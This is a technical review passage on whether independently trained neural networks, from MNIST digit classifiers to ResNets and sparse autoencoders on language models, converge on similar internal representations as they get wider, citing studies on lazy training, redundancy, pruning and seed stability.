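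In practice, people don't lower the learning rate that quickly. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, found that the best learning rates for fully connected networks on MNIST fell more slowly than 1/h. Rates that fall as 1/√h are common in other networks. With squared error, such rates make training diverge in very wide networks. With cross-entropy, the logits affect training only through the softmax probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1. The logits can therefore grow very large while the loss and the hidden values remain stable.

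Haas and colleagues proved that, in networks with at least two hidden layers, the hidden layers can keep learning features at any width when trained with cross-entropy and a learning rate of 1/√h. With one hidden layer, the rough calculation above gives a movement of only 1/h per step at this rate, so a very wide digit classifier could still be lazy.

Larger starting weights also usually make training lazier, but *Get rich quick* (2024) shows that their relative size in different layers matters too. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes all these choices as a single scale, from lazy training to full feature learning. The switch between the two is abrupt in an infinitely wide network but gradual at any finite width, so most digit classifiers will be somewhere in between. Those with only a few units have to change their weights a good deal.

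### The same agreement from different causes

Agreement between outputs can't show whether wide networks are lazy. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) trained networks with three hidden layers to sort Fashion-MNIST images into two groups. They varied the width and the output scale, and trained 20 networks at each setting. The boundary between lazy and feature training depended on √h times their scale factor, which is the quantity hs from above. The variance between runs fell as 1/h on both sides of that boundary. The results on MNIST were similar.

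Geiger and colleagues subtracted each network's starting output, which removes one source of variation between runs, although they report that leaving it in made no difference at ordinary scales. They had to cut the training set from 10,000 images to 1,000 to see the 1/h law clearly, because larger training sets require wider networks for the law to appear. When hs was extremely small, the variance between runs rose sharply instead.

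With 10,000 MNIST training images, fully connected networks did better with lazy training than with feature learning, except when the input was only the first ten principal components, where feature learning did about as well or slightly better. A wide MNIST classifier could therefore be accurate and agree with other runs without having learned any features. Widening a network with a fixed scale factor increases hs, so an experiment on width can unintentionally move from feature learning into lazy training.

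The explanations differ more in what they predict for the hidden layer:

| Explanation | What extra units add | Movement of hidden units in training | Partners for individual units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | New features | Large | More common with width, unless units blend features |
| Averaging over trained units | Less noise around the same features | Large | Not needed |
| Lazy training | A larger sample of random features | Small | Not needed |

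When two runs agree after learning features, training on the digits and their labels has moved both sets of units towards similar features. Two lazy runs agree because their starting weights came from the same distribution, and training on shuffled labels would leave their features almost unchanged. The lazy runs therefore haven't learned the same features, even if their CKA is close to 1.

Chizat and colleagues used a simple test for lazy training that would also work on a digit classifier. They recorded which inputs activated each ReLU unit before and after training, and calculated how often the two records agreed. Agreement close to 100 per cent is a strong sign that training was lazy.

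### Near-copies within a wide layer

Wide networks trained on MNIST contain a lot of repetition. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) trained networks with four hidden layers of 512 units on the odd-or-even digit task described earlier. They kept a random group of units in the last hidden layer, set the others to zero and measured the accuracy without retraining. They repeated this with 500 random groups of each size.

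Groups of about 50 units or more classified almost all the training images correctly. Beyond that size, the gap between their test error and that of an average over 20 networks shrank roughly as 1/√w, where w is the number of units kept. The gap shrank at the same rate for complete networks of increasing width. An earlier version of the paper, *Representation mitosis in wide neural networks* (2021), reports that weighted sums of 64 random units could reproduce 99.9 per cent of the variance in the values of all 512 units. The remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. The layer therefore held about ten near-copies of one representation, each spread over about 50 units.

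This pattern would arise if added units first contributed new information and then averaged out noise. Up to a certain size, adding units to a group improved accuracy faster than averaging could, which suggests that the units brought new information. Beyond that size, added units mostly reduced noise. The near-copies are whole groups, so a unit in one group needn't have a close match in another.

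Near-copies within one network don't prove that separate runs agree, since each run could repeat a different representation. But the earlier version also found that, on MNIST, averaging the outputs of n separate networks was about as accurate as training one network n times as wide. Judged by accuracy, then, separate networks behaved much like the groups inside a wide one.

On CIFAR-10, a single wide network reached about 96.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.2 per cent for an average of narrower networks that used the same amount of memory. Averaging should have closed this gap if the narrow networks differed only by noise. They probably lacked features that the wide network had, as the coverage explanation would predict.

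Training seems to create the near-copies, at least on CIFAR-10, where the reconstruction errors became less correlated during training. This matters because the MNIST networks received only ten numbers per image, so even an untrained layer might be quite repetitive. The near-copies on CIFAR-10 also required weight decay, but on MNIST the 1/√w law held more closely without regularisation.

Doimo and colleagues found no near-copies in networks that had not fitted their training images. A ResNet-50 with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer still misclassified about 8 per cent of its ImageNet training images, and groups of its units remained different from one another. A digit classifier with a handful of units can't fit its training images either, so it probably has no spare copies to average.

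### Do wide networks use their extra weights?

If a wide network needed only the features of a narrow one, most of its weights should be removable. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues tested this in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024), using MNIST networks with two hidden layers. The standard network had 300 and 100 units in those layers, and the others ranged from a tenth to five times that width. After training, the researchers removed the smallest weights in each layer, 2 per cent at a time and without retraining, until accuracy had dropped by 5 per cent.

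| Width relative to standard | Weights before pruning | Share still needed | Number still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | About 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | About 64,000 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | About 115,000 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | About 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | About 622,000 |

The widest networks needed 32 per cent of their weights. If they had needed only as many weights as the standard networks, the share would have been 6 per cent. A wide network could in principle copy a narrow one, set its other weights to zero and leave the extra units unused, but training never produced such a solution.

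This is compatible with near-copies. If ten copies contribute equally, their weights are similar in size, so removing the smallest weights takes some from all ten instead of deleting nine. Removing whole units at random is a better test for copies. Schoots and colleagues cite work by Casper and colleagues, who did this and found that wider networks needed a smaller share of their units. The pruned MNIST networks may also have had fewer copies than Doimo's, because Schoots and colleagues used no weight decay and stopped training at a loss of 0.2, before the networks had fitted all their images.

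Schoots and colleagues also compared ten seeds at each width by recording which validation images each network got right. They mapped the results, placing similar networks close together. The widest networks clustered together, while the narrowest were very dissimilar. Greater accuracy is less likely to explain the cluster because all the networks stopped training at the same loss. However, such maps can distort distances.

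Schoots and colleagues also measured the overlap between the smallest 40 per cent of weights before and after training. In lazy training the weights hardly move, so this overlap should be high. They reported 25.5 per cent in the first layer of the narrowest networks and only 3.1 per cent in the widest. Taken literally, the low overlap in the widest networks is the opposite of what lazy training would produce. But they put the overlap expected by chance at 16 per cent, which is right only if they measured it as a share of all the weights. On that scale it can't exceed 40 per cent, yet some of their figures for convolutional networks are close to 60. Because the scale is unclear, we can't tell from these figures whether the wide MNIST networks were lazy.

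## When do wide networks still learn different things?

Extra width gives a network more ways to compute the same answers, so wide networks can classify every image the same way and still have very different hidden layers. In linear networks, favoring small weights or small hidden values removes most of this freedom. Very large image classifiers can also develop a strong hidden signal that differs between seeds. Networks trained to split a language model's activity into features usually share fewer of those features as they get wider.

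### The same function from different hidden layers

A linear network's output depends only on the product AW of its outgoing weights A and incoming weights W, so its hidden units can be mixed in any reversible way without changing the output, as long as the outgoing weights undo the mixing. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how much the hidden layer can still vary once the squared error is as low as possible. The results apply when the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, which for ten digits means at least ten units.

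In linear digit classifiers, reaching the minimum error guarantees a shared feature space only up to ten hidden units. With exactly ten, the task uses every hidden dimension, so runs that reach the minimum can differ only in how they mix the same features. An eleventh unit can carry information unrelated to the labels, as long as the outgoing weights keep it from affecting the output.

Braun and colleagues describe four classes of minimum-error solution, which differ in what else they minimize, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

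| Class | What has the smallest possible size | Are the similarities between images fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing further | No |
| Least squares | The product AW | No |
| Minimum representation norm | Hidden values on the training images, plus outgoing weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | Incoming weights, plus outgoing weights | Yes |

In the general and least-squares classes, the hidden values are nearly arbitrary. For a small task about a hierarchy of items, Braun and colleagues found weights that gave the best possible outputs while the hidden values formed the shape of an elephant. Within each minimum-norm class, all solutions have the same hidden values up to a rotation or reflection, so linear CKA between any two is 1. Solutions from different minimum-norm classes can still differ, unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

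The hidden values of ReLU networks can also vary without changing the networks' answers. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then altered its hidden values for 1,024 training images until together they resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same digit as before. This edit did not preserve the logits, but they could also scramble the similarities between the images' hidden values with changes that left the logits exactly the same.

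### What would favour one hidden layer over another?

A linear network's accuracy on new images depends only on the product of its weight matrices, AW, so it can't determine which hidden layer the network ends up with. Random noise in the pixels favours the least-squares class of solutions, but networks in that class can still have different hidden values.

Noise in the weights is different. Suppose a unit has one input, and its incoming weight w and outgoing weight a have to multiply to 1. If small random errors with variance σ² affect both weights, the output for an input of 1 has a variance of about

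σ² × (a² + w²)

This is 2σ² when both weights are 1, but about 100σ² when they are 10 and 0.1. For a whole network, Braun and colleagues proved that suitably scaled weight noise adds a penalty proportional to the size of the hidden values plus the size of the outgoing weights. Only the minimum-representation class minimizes this penalty.

They tested the idea on eight MNIST networks, again with 1,024 ReLU units, by making altered copies that computed the same function on the data. Some copies had rescaled units, some had extra units with no outgoing weights, and some had duplicated units. Weight noise raised test error faster in all the copies than in the originals, though the increase was smaller with duplicated units because their errors partly averaged out. Pixel noise harmed copies more than the originals only when the copies had altered weights on input directions that never vary in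 the training data.

Braun and colleagues made these copies by hand, so the experiment shows which hidden layers are possible rather than which ones training produces. The originals, trained from small starting weights, had hidden layers that reflected the ten classes. How well one linear network's hidden values predicted another's depended mainly on the class of solution each had, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. A high regression score is therefore weak evidence that two networks work alike.

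### A proof of perfect alignment and six ways to break it

Training can remove the freedom without any explicit penalty. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves this for linear networks placed between two fixed, reversible linear maps. The networks can differ in width, depth and fixed maps, and each can receive its own reversible transformation of the inputs. After training, every layer of every network gives the same similarities between inputs, apart from an overall scale.

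The proof relies on an approximation. Gradient descent with small batches and steps of size η behaves roughly as if it were minimising

loss + η × average squared gradient on single examples

Noisy labels leave some gradient on each example even when the loss is at its minimum. Training then favours the minimum-loss solutions with the smallest gradients. In a two-layer network, the gradient on the outgoing weights is proportional to the hidden values, and the gradient on the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weights. If the noise is equally strong in every output, the resulting penalty on gradient size has the same form as the loss added by weight noise, so training favours the minimum-representation class.

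Ziyin and Chuang list six conditions that break the alignment. Most of them matter less for two runs of the same MNIST training setup than for the very different networks that the theorem covers.

| Condition | Why alignment fails | Two runs of one MNIST recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Hidden values depend on each network's transformation of the inputs | No obstacle, since both runs receive the same pixels |
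| Infinitely small steps | A starting imbalance between layers never disappears | Real steps are finite, but the start may leave a trace |
| Different transformations of the labels | The solution depends on the form of the labels | Doesn't arise |
| A saddle or poor local minimum | The network has not learned the whole task | A real risk in narrow networks |
| Information that only one network receives | Its hidden values reflect that information | Doesn't arise |
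| The "edge of stability" | The loss is too steep around the aligned solution for training to settle there | Possible |

When two linear networks of the same depth receive the same inputs, weight decay leads their matching layers to the same similarities. This is consistent with Braun and colleagues, since weight decay favours small weights and the minimum-weight class has fixed similarities. The entry on weight decay seems to contradict them because Ziyin and Chuang's counterexample uses networks with differently transformed inputs.

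Linear networks trained with infinitely small steps also end up near the minimum-weight class if their starting weights are tiny. For a linear unit with one output, such steps keep a² − |w|² at its starting value, so two runs that start with different values of this quantity keep different balances between their layers. Tiny starting weights make the quantity close to zero in every run.

A more serious problem for digits is that the proof requires the remaining errors to be independent of the input, while a digit classifier makes larger errors on ambiguous handwriting. Ziyin and Chuang note that alignment is no longer perfect in such cases. The theorem also can't explain a gradual increase in agreement with width, because once the layers have enough units to compute the correct map (at most ten for ten outputs), adding more doesn't change the alignment.

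### A block of layers that differs between seeds

In some large networks, separate runs have clearly different hidden layers. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets up to ten times the standard width on CIFAR-10, with ten seeds for each size. They used unbiased CKA to compare every pair of layers within a network. In the wider and deeper networks, a long stretch of consecutive layers had almost identical representations. On a chart of all layer pairs, these layers appear as a bright square, which Nguyen and colleagues call the block structure.

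The block appears because a single principal component accounts for most of the variance in these layers' hidden values, and each layer passes it on to the next. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this component, the block almost disappeared.

Every large network had a block, but its size and position varied between seeds, and the layers in one run's block were very different from those in another's. Layers outside the blocks were fairly similar across runs. In narrow networks without a block, layers from different runs showed much the same pattern of similarity as layers within a single run.

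A low CKA between two blocks may exaggerate the difference. Suppose 10 per cent of the variance in each network lies along a direction they share, and the other 90 per cent lies along a direction unrelated to anything in the other network. Then

CKA = 0.1² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.01

The networks would seem to have almost nothing in common, even though each differs from the others in only one direction. That direction may also have little effect on the networks' answers. Linear classifiers trained on successive layers hardly improved within the block, and Nguyen and colleagues could delete some of its layers with little loss of accuracy.

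Whether the block appears depends on a network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on smaller parts of CIFAR-10, narrower networks developed a block too. This may explain why Kornblith and colleagues earlier found that CKA between runs approached 1 as width increased. Agreement between runs could rise with width until a network becomes very large for its data, and then fall in the layers that form a block.

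A digit classifier with one hidden layer can't have a block of similar layers. It could still have one dominant direction that differs between seeds, although a tiny classifier trained on 60,000 images is far from the conditions in which Nguyen and colleagues found the block.

### Wider autoencoders share fewer features

Sparse autoencoders give the clearest evidence against a general rule that wider networks agree more across runs. A sparse autoencoder takes the hidden values from one layer of another network, usually a language model, and computes a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any one input. It is trained to rebuild the original hidden values as a weighted sum of the active features. Researchers use these autoencoders to find features that people can interpret, so it matters whether training with a different seed would produce the same ones.

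Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its incoming and outgoing weight vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. With 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two runs shared 42 per cent of their features. With about 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B, they shared 30 per cent.

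These two figures don't isolate the effect of width, because the language models differ. But when Paulo and Belrose varied only the number of features on Pythia, the overlap also fell as the autoencoders widened. The exact numbers are less certain than the trend. An earlier post from EleutherAI, their research group, reported the same decline but gave an overlap of 53 per cent for the same size of autoencoder on the same layer.

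Training length matters as well. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports an overlap between seeds of 0.198 for autoencoders with 16,384 features and 0.307 for those with 2,048, at a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9. The narrower autoencoders had seen half as much data. Overlap rose with training in the wider ones, so more training on its own can't explain the narrower ones' higher overlap, but the two sizes also differed in other settings.

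Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the effect of width depends on the language model and layer. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs.

| Language model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
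| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% | 44.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 47.0% | 43.3% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 56.9% | 31.6% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 46.1% | 52.7% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 7 | 65.3% | 64.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3% | 54.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 62.9% | 50.9% |

Between the smallest and largest sizes, the stable share fell in seven of the nine cases, sometimes only slightly, and rose in the other two. With longer training in the main GPT-2 experiment, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell at first but levelled off at about 8 per cent.

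### Why autoencoders differ from classifiers

A digit classifier only has to get ten logits right, so once it has learned the useful features, extra units can repeat them and average out noise. An autoencoder has to reconstruct hundreds of hidden values, and a finer set of features can keep lowering its error. It also uses only a few features at a time (64 out of 16,384 in the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues), so it can do little averaging over near-copies. Extra units are therefore more likely to learn rarer and more specific features, and there may be many equally good sets of these. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local minima of the autoencoder's loss.

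The overlap also depends on the type of autoencoder. Those in the table keep a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap when the autoencoder was instead trained with a penalty on the total strength of its features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, this penalty made almost every feature reappear in at least some runs, but the autoencoders rebuilt the hidden values less accurately.

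Two runs can also share a feature space and still have low overlap scores, because the scores count individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that rarely reappeared lay mostly in a smaller set of directions, which was much the same in every run. They reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed. A feature they learned in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run, although the runs largely agreed on the plane itself.

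The unstable features were also less important. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them hurt the language model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. So the autoencoder results fit the classifier evidence better than the overlap figures suggest, since widening convolutional networks didn't make their individual units match better either.

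### Do larger models converge on one representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious version of the convergence claim, which extends far beyond separate runs of one network. It proposes that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with images and text as two kinds of shadow.

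Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by their nearest neighbours on a set of photographs. Models that did well on more tasks in a standard benchmark were more alike. They also found that better language models agreed more closely with vision models, using Wikipedia images and captions. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

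"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why larger models might learn more similar representations. If an ideal representation exists, a large model is more likely to get close to it, while two small models may settle for different substitutes. Training on many tasks also rules out representations that work for only a few. Finally, large models may have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. The argument depends on something like this bias, because capacity alone also makes room for more solutions, as the linear networks show.

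Koepke and colleagues argue that the evidence for agreement between images and text is fragile, because shared neighbours largely disappear in a much larger collection of images. Models that take the same kind of input still agreed strongly in that test, so it gives little reason to doubt agreement between digit classifiers, which all receive the same pixels. Researchers remain divided on the wider hypothesis of convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it "overwhelming", but leaves open how width and depth affect similarity scores. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern in video and text models as in image and text models.

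Neither side's evidence can show whether the MNIST pattern is general. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and accept that special-purpose systems may rely on shortcuts. A digit classifier has one narrow task, so their hypothesis doesn't predict that separate runs will agree.

### Separating width from everything else

Huh and colleagues report that similarity increases with performance, rather than a trend with width. Their vision models also differed in architecture, objective and training data, so wider layers may have had little to do with the increase. Larger language models in the same family usually have more layers as well as wider ones.

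Widening a network and adding training data can have opposite effects. Nguyen and colleagues produced a block either by widening a network or by giving it fewer training images. If a wider network also gets more data, as large models often do, the block may never appear. Agreement between runs could therefore rise when width and data increase together, even if it would fall when only width increases.

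Networks with equal accuracy can still make different errors. Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 networks with 62 layers and 100 with 14 layers that were twice as wide, and both groups averaged about 94 per cent on CIFAR-10. The two groups tended to misclassify different images, and they differed much more than two groups of the same design did. On ImageNet, wide networks were slightly better at recognising structures and landscapes (74.9 against 74.6 per cent), while deep ones were slightly better at recognising consumer goods.

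MNIST classifiers with one hidden layer avoid some of these problems, because the depth is fixed and every width can use the same images. But each extra unit adds parameters, so width still can't be separated from total size, and accuracy rises with both. Results from large models may also not apply well to networks this small. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that behaviour shared across many networks is evidence that a general theory is emerging, but they expect that theory to break down in many small-scale cases.
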